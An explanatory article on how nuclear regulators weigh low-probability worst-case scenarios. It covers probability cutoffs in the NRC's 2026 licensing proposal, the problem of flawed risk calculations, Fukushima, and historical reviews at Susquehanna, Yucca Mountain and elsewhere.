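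The International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor design requirements, revised in 2016, call for the "practical elimination" of accident sequences that would cause an early or large release of radioactivity. A designer can meet this requirement by making the sequence physically impossible, or by showing "with a high level of confidence" that it is extremely unlikely to arise. The usual examples include a burst reactor vessel and a core melt that bypasses the containment. In both cases the damage is hard to limit afterwards, so designers have to rely almost entirely on prevention.

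The requirements set no number for "extremely unlikely". In 2013 the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association added that a designer cannot claim practical elimination just by showing that a sequence falls below a general probability cutoff. The condition about confidence matters for unvetted analyses because it makes poor understanding of a scenario an obstacle to dismissing it, whereas a purely numerical rule would let a designer dismiss the scenario by calculating a low frequency for it. However, two regulators can disagree about whether the same evidence is good enough, and the word "elimination" may lead the public to think the accident cannot happen.

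The NRC has also used frequency to choose which accidents to study, including in its 2012 study of accident consequences.

### The July 2026 licensing proposal

Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". In response, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing, would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in the general rules for the first time. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman, gives the numbers from the draft guidance.

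The numbers are frequencies of initiating events, such as a pipe break or a loss of outside power, per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). An event expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years belongs in the design basis, and the applicant must analyse it with traditional conservative methods. For events expected between once in 10,000 and once in a million reactor-years, the applicant may use realistic assumptions and best estimates. Anything rarer is "non-credible" and gets "no regulatory treatment" unless another regulation specifically requires it, according to the NRC's public meeting presentation *Executive Order 14300* (2026). The guidance also has qualitative criteria for calling an event non-credible, but the NRC's proposed meaning of "credible" depends largely on frequency.

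The proposal usefully guards against false precision. For the upper two categories, applicants would compare the cutoff with the upper 95 percent confidence bound on an event's frequency. If the best estimate is 1 in 5 million but the data are so thin that the upper bound is ten times higher, the event counts as 1 in 500,000 and stays in the assessment. An unfamiliar hazard should therefore be harder to dismiss than a well-measured one, provided that the analyst acknowledges how uncertain the estimate is.

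How applicants group events can determine which ones they must assess. Five kinds of coolant leak, each expected once in 2 million reactor-years, would all be non-credible if an applicant listed them separately, but as a group they would be expected once in 400,000 reactor-years and would need an assessment. The draft guidance covers grouping for this reason. The cutoff also applies to each reactor separately. If an event were just below it at all 94 US reactors, it would happen at one of them about once in 11,000 years, and a plant may have many kinds of event just below the cutoff.

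Applying the cutoff to initiating events, and not to whole accident sequences, can keep an event in the assessment but may still leave out some of the accidents it could lead to. Suppose a loss of power happens once in 20,000 reactor-years and the backup system then fails one time in a thousand. The whole sequence happens once in 20 million reactor-years, so a cutoff on sequences might exclude it. The draft guidance would keep the loss of power in the assessment. But in the middle category the analyst may assume that equipment works unless the initiating event disables it, so the assessment might never cover the case in which the backup fails. The applicant would still have to show that the plant has enough layers of protection and check for "cliff-edge effects", where a slightly worse event causes a much worse outcome.

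The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the approach viable but suggested adding limits on consequences within each category. It also doubted the draft guidance's claim that a plant complying with the existing rules automatically has enough layers of protection. Regulators wrote those rules from experience with large water-cooled reactors. New designs with unfamiliar coolants have little operating history, so their event frequencies are based on the least data.

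The definitions would apply to applications submitted from 180 days after a final rule took effect, and existing licensees could adopt them voluntarily. The NRC acknowledges that some events now considered could be excluded as non-credible. The analysis of a substantial release of radioactivity from the fuel, which descends from the 1962 bounding case, would remain. Because the thresholds are in guidance, an applicant could also argue for different ones without requesting an exemption. The NRC took comments until 31 August and estimated that it would publish the final rule in December 2026. In July, its chairman, Ho Nieh, had put the Commission's review "around the end of this year or perhaps early next year", according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

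### When the calculation is wrong

A regulator can't apply a probability cutoff to a scenario without an estimate of its probability. Many unvetted analyses, such as the retired engineer's memo about the dam, don't include one. The regulator may then turn to the official calculation, which does include one but could be wrong.

Three researchers at Oxford worked out what follows from this. A calculated probability, wrote Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, is really the probability of the event *if the argument behind the calculation is sound*. To get the probability of the event itself, one has to add the case in which the argument is flawed:

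P(X) = P(X|sound) × P(sound) + P(X|flawed) × P(flawed)

Here X is the catastrophe. Suppose a report calculates the risk as 1 in a billion. The report looks very solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe is unlikely, and we put its probability in that case at 1 in 1,000 as well. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

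The risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the answer. If the report had found a risk of 1 in 10, the second term would have made almost no difference, so the problem is specific to very small probabilities.

To judge whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is reasonable, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. One statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Flawed papers often escape retraction, which suggests that 1 in 1,000 is optimistic. But biomedical retraction rates are only a rough guide to the chance of a flaw in a reactor study that several teams have examined, and many flaws would barely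 affect the final number.

They also divided soundness into parts. The background theory has to be adequate, the model has to represent the situation adequately, and the calculations have to be correct:

P(sound) = P(theory) × P(model|theory) × P(calculation)

Repeating the arithmetic checks only the last part of an analysis. In a flood study, the arithmetic may be correct even though the model leaves out debris.

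The objection that extra uncertainty might just as well lower the risk holds for mid-range estimates, but a risk of 1 in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. A more serious objection is that the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw are both guesses. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to find accurate values for them, but argue that crude ones are enough to change how we see a calculation. Crude values can cast doubt on the 1 in a billion, but they can't replace it. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000 and the risk given a flaw is 1 in a million, the total risk rises only to 1.1 in a billion. If both numbers are 1 in 100, the total is 1 in 10,000. A regulator could defend either pair, and the totals differ by a factor of about 90,000.

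The argument also raises a problem for the cutoffs. If the original guesses are treated as yearly figures, the second term alone is 1 in a million. That equals the NRC's proposed cutoff for non-credible events and is a hundred times the cutoff for Yucca Mountain, so no accident could fall below either one, however good the calculation. It seems best to read these cutoffs as conventions about the results of an approved method, which engineers use to decide when they may stop. They are poor evidence that an excluded accident would happen less than once in a million years. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, once spoke in Oxford of far smaller probabilities, below 1 in 10⁴⁰, but the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is surely greater than that.

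A second, independent analysis makes it less likely that an accident is wrongly left out, because both analyses would have to be flawed. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. A second analysis helps much less if it uses the same flood records or computer model as the first.

An alarming analysis that gives no probability, such as the engineer's memo, cannot be compared with a cutoff, but it may be evidence that the official study omitted something. If reading the memo raises a regulator's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, and the other guesses in the formula stay the same, the total risk rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. That is a reason to have someone check the memo, even if most such memos turn out to be wrong.

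### Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast, which opened in 1971, was designed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on waves that reached a nearby port after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. In 2002 the owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers.

That same year, the government's earthquake research headquarters warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. It put the chance over thirty years at about 20 percent for the whole trench and about 6 percent for any particular stretch. The second figure is roughly 1 in 500 a year, twenty times the frequency at which the NRC's draft guidance would include an event in the design basis.

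The estimated frequency was therefore not low enough to exclude the scenario, but people excluded it because they didn't trust the estimate. In 2003 the headquarters rated the reliability of its own estimate C on a scale from A to D, and the government's disaster planners left the scenario out of their plans. In 2008 TEPCO commissioned a calculation of what such an earthquake would do at the plant, which gave a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. The ground beside the oldest four reactors stood 10 metres above the sea. Managers decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the question further, and the plant continued to operate without new defences against a wave of that size. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011.

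Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site, where the water reached about 15 metres above sea level in places. The flood disabled cooling pumps, switchgear and most of the emergency generators, and three reactor cores melted.

The unvetted calculation came close to the actual tsunami height, but it assumed an earthquake of a little over magnitude 8, which was too small. None of the estimates that TEPCO used for the plant included a rupture as large as the real one. The 5.7-metre figure and its later revisions were only as reliable as the method behind them, which had failed to anticipate an earthquake of that size.

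Acting on the 2008 tsunami estimate might not have prevented the accident. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for failing to order new defences at Fukushima Daiichi. The majority reasoned that a sea wall designed for that estimate would mainly have protected the south side of the site, while the real tsunami also came from the east. One justice dissented, arguing that watertight protection for the buildings and equipment could have prevented the accident.

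## How regulators check an alarming analysis

Asking for a review, as TEPCO's managers did in 2008, can be a way to postpone a decision, but a review can also settle a dispute or reveal a danger the original analyst missed. Four American cases are documented well enough to show how reviewers worked and how much the estimates changed.

### The fuel pools at Susquehanna

Used reactor fuel gives off heat for years, so plants store it under water in cooled pools. In 1992 David Lochbaum and Donald Prevatte, contract engineers for Pennsylvania Power and Light, were working on a plan to raise the power of the company's two Susquehanna reactors. Lochbaum was studying the pool cooling, and Prevatte was studying the ventilation of the building that holds both reactor and pool. In *Susquehanna Spent Fuel Pool Concerns, and How I Ended Up at UCS*, Lochbaum (2011) recalled that they found a problem while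 reviewing each other's work. The ventilation designers had allowed for about 1.5 megawatts of heat from motors, pipes and light bulbs, but the stored fuel could add up to 3.7 megawatts. The pool's cooling system normally carried that heat away, but the plant's safety analyses assumed the system would be off during a reactor accident.

In the engineers' scenario, a pipe breaks in the reactor, and the plant's electrical controls cut power to the pumps that cool the stored fuel pool. The pool boils. Emergency ventilation spreads the steam through the building, where heat and moisture disable the equipment that cools the reactor core, and condensed water floods the basement. Radiation keeps workers from going in to restore the cooling. The core melts, the stored fuel fails and the containment is lost. In November 1992 the engineers sent this scenario to the NRC as a formal defect report, consisting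 mostly of their correspondence with the company.

NRC staff first assessed the risk in early 1993. According to a letter the NRC sent to a congressman in August 1994, they judged it low because several unlikely things had to happen together, but they accepted that some of the concerns about pool cooling were valid. Lochbaum wrote that a copy shop had left every other page out of many attachments, and that the agency dismissed the report without noticing the missing pages. Only his account supports this, and it can't be true of the NRC's later work, which was detailed. The engineers wrote to governors, senators and congressional committees. The NRC met them in public in October 1993, and its staff then drew up a plan for examining the technical points.

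The staff also had to decide whether the scenario was part of the plant's licensing basis, the body of findings and commitments behind its licence. In NRC's *Susquehanna Steam Electric Station, Units 1 and 2, Spent Fuel Pool Cooling* (1994), a letter to the engineers, they decided that it was not. The original safety evaluation had approved the pool cooling without discussing whether a reactor accident could disable it, so the staff treated the link as outside the basis. In effect, the plant did not have to withstand the scenario, which made changes harder to require. The NRC must order changes that a plant needs to comply with its licence or to protect the public adequately, but it must show that any other change would improve safety substantially and justify the cost. In the letter, the staff also let the plant keep running because the combination of events was improbable. They circulated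 their probability calculation seven months later.

Holahan (1994), in *409th ACRS Meeting*, sent that draft evaluation to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in October. Much of it relied on the company's calculations, which the staff had audited at the company's headquarters. The calculations supported the engineers' account of a boiling pool. They showed that steam would condense in the system that filters the building's air and vents it outdoors, and that within several days water would spill into the ducts and might block or break them. The staff then asked about an earthquake that stopped the cooling of both pools at once. The company recalculated the time and got about 17 hours. The staff wrote that these results "largely confirm the contentions" of the two engineers.

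The engineers had a weaker case on how the chain of events would start. They assumed a large release of radioactivity inside the building right after the pipe break because they read NRC guidance as requiring it. The agency had used this kind of bounding assumption since 1962 to judge reactor sites. The staff replied that radiation would keep workers out only if the core were already severely damaged, which the emergency cooling systems make very unlikely. The engineers' argument was somewhat circular, since it assumed a badly damaged core to explain how the core would be damaged.

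Although the staff could have rejected the scenario at that point, they worked with Pacific Northwest Laboratory to estimate how often any cause, including power cuts, earthquakes and floods, would bring the pools close to boiling. They found that the risk was low, but had been about four times higher before the company made changes during the review. The company had agreed to leave the gates between the two pools open so that either reactor's systems could cool both. It had also put pool temperature and water-level gauges in the control room, improved its procedures, and arranged operations so that the pools would take at least 25 hours to start boiling after a loss of cooling.

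In 1996 the NRC's senior manager asked a different office to look again. For *Operating Experience Feedback Report* (1997), Ibarra, Jones and colleagues visited six sites, interviewed the two engineers and reviewed more than twelve years of operating records. Ibarra told the commissioners at the NRC's *Briefing on Spent Fuel Pool Study* (1996) that they had started with about 700 documented events and kept about 260. Idaho National Engineering Laboratory used the records to correct the first laboratory's model. The table gives both laboratories' estimates of how often Susquehanna's pools would come close to boiling after the company's changes.

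| Cause | Pacific Northwest | Idaho |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 33,000 years |
| Loss of water from the pool | 1 in a million years | 1 in 50,000 years |
| All causes | 1 in 50,000 years | 1 in 20,000 years |

The total rose by a factor of two and a half, and the estimate for lost water by a factor of twenty. The first laboratory had not considered major losses through leaking seals or wrongly set valves credible. But the records showed that American pools lost more than a foot of water about once per 100 reactor-years, or roughly once a year across the 109 plants then operating. None of those losses uncovered any fuel. The longest failures of pool cooling went unnoticed for most of their duration.

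Ibarra and colleagues called Lochbaum and Prevatte's scenario "a credible event, but less likely than other events". The two engineers were right that a pool could endanger a reactor, but they had not picked the most likely way for it to happen. Neither laboratory could estimate the chance of core damage to better than an order of magnitude, and Ibarra and colleagues warned that their figures needed more work before anyone based a regulation on them.

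The review changed much less at other plants. NRC staff found that existing equipment gave adequate protection, though some designs made pool cooling less reliable. They proposed a rule in 1997, but the Commission told them not to issue it, and the agency closed the question in 2001 without new requirements, according to NRC's *Issue 173 Spent Fuel Storage Pool Operating Facilities*. In April 2011 Lochbaum wrote that fuel in at least two of Fukushima's pools appeared to have overheated. Later inspections showed that the pools had kept their fuel covered. But operators had been unable to tell how much water was left, and in 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to install reliable level gauges. Fifteen years earlier, Ibarra and colleagues had recommended assessing each plant's need for better pool instruments.

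### Steam explosions inside the reactor

The NRC's own Reactor Safety Study of 1975 raised a different scenario, in which a molten core falls into water at the bottom of the reactor vessel. If the melt breaks into fine drops, it can turn the water to steam almost instantly, causing an explosion. The explosion throws water and melt up against the vessel's lid, the bolts fail together, and the lid flies off and breaks through the containment. This scenario was especially frightening because it could happen before people nearby had left. The study put the chance at about 1 in 100 for each meltdown, with an upper bound of 1 in 10.

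These figures were largely judgment, and later estimates covered several orders of magnitude. The disagreement is easy to understand if one writes the probability as a chain, with each step depending on the ones before it:

P(failure) = P(enough melt mixes with water) × P(violent explosion) × P(lid breaks free) × P(lid pierces containment)

An analyst who gives each of the four steps a 1 in 10 chance gets 1 in 10,000 for the whole sequence, while one who uses 1 in 3 gets about 1 in 80. In the early 1980s, neither could have shown that the other was wrong, because nobody had tested large amounts of molten reactor fuel in water.

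The NRC convened a group of specialists from universities, laboratories and industry. Their report, *A Review of the Current Understanding of the Potential for Containment Failure* (NRC, 1985), included each member's separate answers. They agreed that the probability of containment failure was low, but not on how to calculate it. They also rejected the method of a study from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, which had found that existing knowledge was compatible with almost any probability. The argument continued in the journals, where Berman (1987), in *A Critique of Three Methodologies for Estimating the Probability of Containment Failure*, compared methods and concluded that all of them involved significant uncertainties.

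Later experiments strengthened the conclusion. The 1985 group had relied heavily on Sandia tests in which a few kilograms of molten iron and aluminium oxide often exploded in water but turned only a few percent of their heat into mechanical work. In the early 1990s, European Commission researchers at Ispra in Italy poured more than 100 kilograms of molten uranium and zirconium oxides, the main ingredients of a melted core, into water without an explosion. In smaller tests at the same site, aluminium oxide exploded violently but the reactor material did not. Other experiments showed that steam pushes water away from the falling melt, which limits how much melt can mix with liquid water before an explosion starts.

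A second group met in June 1995, and the NRC published its report the following year. Nine of the eleven experts considered the issue resolved from a risk perspective, meaning that the probability was very low and further research was unlikely to change it enough to matter. The estimates were generally 1 in 1,000 per meltdown or lower, at least ten times lower than the 1975 figure. Risk analysts have since mostly left this kind of containment failure out of their studies.

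Korean researchers later got molten reactor material to explode spontaneously, so it explodes more readily than the Ispra tests had suggested. The conclusion still stands because it never depended only on how readily the material explodes. For the lid to burst the containment, a large amount of melt must still mix with water, and the vessel must break in a particular way. The 1995 group also left open some questions about explosions beneath the vessel, where escaping melt could fall into a flooded cavity.

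### Rising water at Yucca Mountain

The Department of Energy planned to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in dry rock, about 300 metres above the water table. In 1987 Jerry Szymanski, a geologist working for the department on the project, argued that the rock would not stay dry. In his theory, stress in the crust gradually opens deep fractures, which fill with water. An earthquake then releases the stress, and the fractures close and force the water upward, perhaps to the surface. The water would flood the repository and could carry radioactive material out. As evidence, he pointed to veins of calcite and opal in faults near the surface, which he thought rising groundwater had left behind.

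After an internal review, the department asked five outside scientists to assess the theory. In 1991 they split, with three rejecting it and two largely supporting it. They had mostly assessed Szymanski's report and existing data. The department had no good way to tell from the split which side had interpreted the veins correctly.

By then the National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies, had set up a larger panel of seventeen. Its report, *Ground Water at Yucca Mountain* (1992), rejected the theory. The panel compared the chemistry of the veins with that of the groundwater and the soil. Isotopes, forms of an element with different masses, can show where a mineral's ingredients came from. The isotopes in the veins fitted rainwater seeping down through the soil much better than groundwater coming up. The panel also estimated that an earthquake could raise the water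 table by a few tens of metres at most, far short of the repository. It thought a wetter climate might also raise the water table and recommended studying that further.

In June 1992, a couple of months after the report, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck about 20 kilometres from the mountain. Water levels in the monitored wells changed by less than a metre. This was consistent with the panel's view, though one moderate earthquake is weak evidence of what a very large one could do.

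The dispute revived in the late 1990s, when Yuri Dublyansky, a Russian geologist working with Szymanski, found that tiny pockets of fluid in the calcite had formed at high temperatures. He took them as signs of hot water from below. A federal review board was unpersuaded but recommended dating the pockets. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, then led a study in which scientists from both sides helped with the sampling and discussed the results. It confirmed that warm fluid had been present, but millions of years ago, when the volcanic rocks were still cooling. Dublyansky continued to disagree about where the fluid had come from, but the study had moved the argument from whether the warm fluid existed to its origin and its age, which mattered most for the repository.

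In March 1995, newspapers reported a still more alarming claim about buried waste by Charles Bowman and Francesco Venneri, physicists at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They argued that the containers would decay after thousands of years and plutonium would spread into the surrounding rock. They said the rock would slow the neutrons and help sustain a chain reaction, which could accelerate as the material spread and end in a nuclear explosion. Los Alamos had about thirty scientists in three teams examine the idea. Critics at the laboratory found serious problems at each stage. The plutonium would have to gather in a very unlikely arrangement, and a reaction would probably heat the rock and shut itself down long before it could explode. Nuclear engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, also concluded that an explosion was not credible. Bowman and Venneri revised their argument and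 published it in 1996. The Department of Energy later excluded chain reactions from its assessment of the repository because it calculated that they were too improbable.

### The worst-case table of 1982

In the early 1980s, the NRC wanted technical advice on where to allow reactors, so Sandia's analysts placed the same imaginary 1,120-megawatt reactor at each of 91 American sites and calculated the effects of five sizes of release in many kinds of weather. Only the largest release, which NRC staff had specified, caused many early deaths. In November 1982, the *Washington Post* and a congressional subcommittee made public the highest figures for each site, without their probabilities. For Indian Point 3, about 40 miles north of New York City, the figures were about 50,000 early deaths and roughly $300 billion in costs.

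The death figure came from the worst weather in the sample. A companion study, *Estimates of the Financial Consequences of Nuclear-Power Reactor Accidents* (Strip, 1982), gives an average of 831 early deaths for the same release at Indian Point. The published peak was about sixty times that average.

Sandia National Laboratories called the figures badly misleading in *Comments on Washington Post / Wire Service Reports* (1982), a letter to the NRC's chairman. It estimated that the largest release would happen once in 100,000 years of reactor operation and that the chance of the worst weather at the same moment was 1 in 10,000, which together gave about once in a billion years. Sandia had left the peaks out of its draft report because it thought they had "no practical significance". The NRC prepared its own explanation, *Description of Risk & Risk Extremes in Sandia Siting Study*. The peaks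 were not secret, since about 450 sheets of microfiche with the raw results were available in the NRC's public document room, but Sandia had not shown readers the peaks alongside their probabilities.

Sandia also disputed the money. The letter explained that one should multiply the $300 billion by the frequency of the accident:

$300 billion × 1/100,000 per year = $3 million

Sandia described the $3 million as the total for the plant's remaining 34 years, but it appears to be a yearly cost, because it multiplies the cost of an accident by the number of accidents per year. If one accident cost $300 billion, the total over 34 years would be $102 million, or about $56 million if later losses are discounted at 4 percent a year.

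The $300 billion was not the cost of one accident. Strip's tables had already added up the years in which an accident could happen. For a single loss of *C* dollars, an accident frequency of *f* per year, a discount rate of *r* and *T* years of operation left, Strip calculated:

lifetime cost = *f* × *C* × (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*

For Indian Point 2, next door, the last part of the formula is about 18, so the table multiplied each dollar of off-site damage by 18 and left readers to supply the frequency. Strip used larger multipliers for clean-up and replacement electricity, which cost money for years after an accident. Multiplying a table entry by a frequency gives a lifetime cost, so Sandia's $3 million was right. The *Post* had mistaken a sum over several decades for the cost of one accident.

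For Indian Point 2, Strip estimated that one accident in the worst class would cost $17.2 billion on average, while the lifetime entry was $281 billion. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected cost is $172,000 a year using the first figure and $2.8 million over the life of the plant using the second.

Sandia's correction was accurate but not very helpful. It never gave the cost of a single accident, so readers were left with an incorrect figure of $300 billion and a reassuring one of $3 million. The figure they needed, $17.2 billion, was in Strip's report. That figure was an average, so the real cost could have been much higher in bad weather, and it also left out indirect costs and medical care.

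Both of Sandia's replies also depended on the 1 in 100,000 figure. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, written after he joined the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2000) used the 1982 peaks to argue that a reactor accident could kill more people than the Nagasaki bomb. He accepted that risk also depends on probability but argued that the industry's probabilities were unreliable. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri were built to the same design, yet their owners estimated in their studies that some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway than at Wolf Creek. This discrepancy is a good reason to distrust a figure as small as once in a billion years, but it does not make the peaks more likely to describe a real accident.

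The NRC recalculated the consequences in its *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* (2012), using newer computer models and details of two real plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia. For the largest release, the 1982 study had predicted averages of 92 early deaths at Peach Bottom and 45 at Surry. The new study predicted essentially none at either. In the new models, accidents developed more slowly, which gave people more time to leave, and released much less radioactive material.

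Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that the chosen scenarios left out the worst accidents. The analysts had generally selected scenarios expected at least once in a million reactor-years, or once in 10 million if the release would bypass the containment. Such a cutoff can leave much of the risk out of the analysis. Suppose one accident happens once in 200,000 reactor-years, and another happens once in 2 million but does a hundred times as much harm. The second contributes ten times as much to the total risk, but a cutoff of once in a million reactor-years would exclude it. The study also left out simultaneous accidents at several reactors, as happened at Fukushima, and accidents in fuel pools.

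The analysts kept a few scenarios below their cutoffs, including a fast-moving loss of all power at Peach Bottom, to see the effect of a quicker accident. Fukushima also gives some support to their smaller release estimates, since three cores melted there and nobody died of acute radiation sickness. The 2012 study is good evidence that the 1982 release was too large for the accidents the analysts examined. It can't rule out the 1982 peaks, because they did not look for the worst accident or examine Indian Point.

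### What made a review convincing

The most useful reviewers brought new evidence. The first panel to review Szymanski's analysis had little new evidence and ended in a vote. The second had isotope measurements, which made one interpretation of the veins much harder to defend. At Susquehanna, the Idaho laboratory kept much of the earlier model but added operating records, and found that water loss was a bigger problem than anyone had calculated. The second steam explosion group could be more confident than the first, largely because of tests done between the two reviews.

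Independence helped mainly when it led reviewers to ask a different question. The second Susquehanna team worked for the same agency as the first and cooperated closely with it, but it examined problems that had occurred in real pools, while the first team had mostly modelled theoretical ones. The power company was the least independent party, yet its own calculations confirmed part of the engineers' case after NRC staff pressed it.

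Publishing the reasoning behind a conclusion let other people see what it depended on. The 1985 group printed its members' separate answers, so readers could see that the members agreed on a low probability for different reasons. Readers can use Strip's formulas to find the error in the *Post*'s table more than forty years later. The Susquehanna review was less open in one respect, because some of the company's calculations used its proprietary computer code, which outsiders could not easily run.

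Reviewers also learned more when they looked beyond the scenario they were given. If NRC staff had asked only whether Lochbaum and Prevatte's exact chain of events was likely, they could have said no and left the Susquehanna pools as they were. The National Research Council's panel likewise asked how high the water could rise from any cause, which led it to consider the climate.

In all four cases, reviewers judged the scenario less likely or less harmful than it had first seemed. But four famous disputes aren't a random sample, so they don't show that alarming analyses are usually exaggerated, and TEPCO's unreviewed tsunami estimate turned out to be close to the real wave. The reviews were also slow. The first Susquehanna evaluation took two and a half years, the National Research Council reported five years after Szymanski's first draft, and the steam explosion question took two decades.

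### Whose checking counts

In October 2026 the NRC issued a rule that lets companies seeking a commercial reactor licence reuse analyses, test data and other information from demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and Defense, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC says it will still review every application independently and that applicants must still meet the same requirements. It received nearly 140 separate comments. Supporters complained that the usual route was slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and two state energy bodies, feared that the departments' secrecy, risk thresholds and containment standards would weaken civilian oversight. In response, the NRC added a statement that the rule does not lower safety standards.

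Regulators often use someone else's data. The NRC relied on the power company's calculations at Susquehanna, and the steam explosion experts relied on tests that other laboratories had run. A test reactor that has operated can provide better evidence about a new design than modelling can. Making a company repeat a sound fuel test because a different department paid for the first one would be wasteful.

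Reusing a department's conclusions is riskier than reusing its measurements. For example, the Department of Energy might decide that a certain accident is too improbable to analyse at a remote test site. Its data could then be accurate but contain nothing about that accident. If the applicant copied the department's list of scenarios along with its measurements, an NRC reviewer could check every number and still miss the gap. The Department of Energy also promotes nuclear power. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and created the NRC as a separate regulator.

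Secrecy could also make a review harder to check. If the evidence behind a department's finding is classified, NRC staff with the right clearance may be able to examine it, but most outside experts will not. Such a review could still be correct, but it would lack the published reasoning that helped outsiders test the other reviews.

The rule lets the NRC ask for more, so a lot depends on whether its staff know what to ask. At Susquehanna, a question about earthquakes cut the estimated life of the ventilation system from several days to 17 hours. The agency has been losing people faster than usual, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", and that interns and fellows would replace them.

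## Keeping a scenario under watch while the plant or aircraft keeps running

A regulator that monitors a scenario lets the plant run during the review, which can take years. It must still reach a conclusion about the scenario, unlike a regulator that has excluded it. Monitoring can look like neglect, because in both cases the plant keeps running and little seems to happen.

To avoid neglect, a scenario under watch needs a named person or office responsible for resolving it. It also needs a deadline, after which permission to operate lapses unless someone renews it and gives reasons. The people exposed to the danger need interim protection. The regulator should state in advance which events, such as a second incident or a bad instrument reading, would force it to act, because there will be pressure to explain an event away once it has happened.

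### The generic issues programme

The NRC has formally tracked scenarios since the late 1970s through its generic issues programme, which handles safety questions that may affect many plants. The NRC's *MD 6.4 Generic Issues Program* (2015) sets out the procedure.

Anyone can propose an issue, and members of the public can do so through a form on the agency's website. The programme does not normally take issues from people who need confidentiality. Staff first check whether the issue is an immediate safety concern. If it is, the office that regulates the affected plants takes it over from the programme. If it isn't, that office writes a "justification for ongoing operation", explaining why the plants can run without remedial action while staff study the issue. Staff check that the justification still holds each time the issue moves forward.

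The issue must then meet seven criteria:

1. It affects public health and safety, security, or the environment through radiation.
2. It applies to at least two facilities or licence holders.
3. No other NRC programme, rule or guidance is already dealing with it.
4. A new or revised rule, policy or guidance document could resolve it.
5. Staff can establish how serious it is in a reasonable time, without long-term research.
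6. It is well defined, discrete and technical.
7. Resolving it may require licence holders to review, analyse or do something.

An issue that fails any one of these criteria leaves the programme. The fifth is a problem for worst-case scenarios because the least understood ones are the most likely to need long research. Steam explosions, which took two decades of experiments to study, would probably have failed it. Managers can send a rejected issue to researchers, but they don't have to.

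A panel of senior managers and experts does the detailed screening, and the whole stage should take 9 to 18 months. A second team then assesses the risk, checks whether plants comply with existing rules and roughly estimates costs and benefits. This work should take one to three years. If the panel agrees that the NRC should act, the regulating office chooses between a rule, an order and a formal notice to plants. The plants make the changes and NRC inspectors verify them. The target for this last stage is five to ten years, so an issue that meets every target takes about 7 to 14 years.

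An issue can therefore close because it failed a criterion, because another programme took it over, because the assessment found no need for action, because the regulating office decided against a new requirement, or because inspectors confirmed that the plants had made the changes. Only the last necessarily involves a physical or procedural change at a plant.

Few proposals get past screening. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Screening and Assessment of Proposed Generic Issues* (2019) covered six that arrived between October 2014 and January 2018. Five had closed at screening, and the sixth, about explosive electrical faults in equipment containing aluminium, was still in assessment after more than two and a half years. The first check took between 11 and 198 days and missed its two-month target in three of the six cases. Delay is most serious at this stage because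 the check includes the search for immediate dangers.

The list has since emptied, and NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* reported no generic issues to Congress for April to September 2025. This could mean that plants have fewer shared problems or that the agency handles them elsewhere. The NRC also has a separate process for spending less effort on questions of very low safety significance. In May 2025 it expanded this process to cover cases where it is unclear whether a plant has met a requirement.

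### Twenty years on the list

In 1996 the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, criticised the programme for letting dangerous problems go uncorrected. Its *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* found that some high-priority issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. At least 62 of the country's 110 operating reactors lacked some of the high-priority improvements required of them, and 76 such improvements were outstanding. Plant operators reported another 389 as complete, but the NRC had not verified them. The group also objected that the NRC called an issue "resolved" both when it imposed a requirement and when it decided that none was needed. Since 1984 the NRC had resolved 33 of 62 high-priority issues without requiring anything.

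The NRC explained the labels in *Appendix G*, its history of the programme. A "high priority" issue was to be resolved as early as practical, but it was generally not serious enough to shut a plant promptly. An issue could also get this label because its risk was unusually uncertain. The agency did not rank issues that might need immediate action and usually dealt with them by order or bulletin. The NRC had concluded that it was spending too much effort on issues that led to no safety improvement, and it raised its thresholds in 1993. It introduced a new tracking system in 1995.

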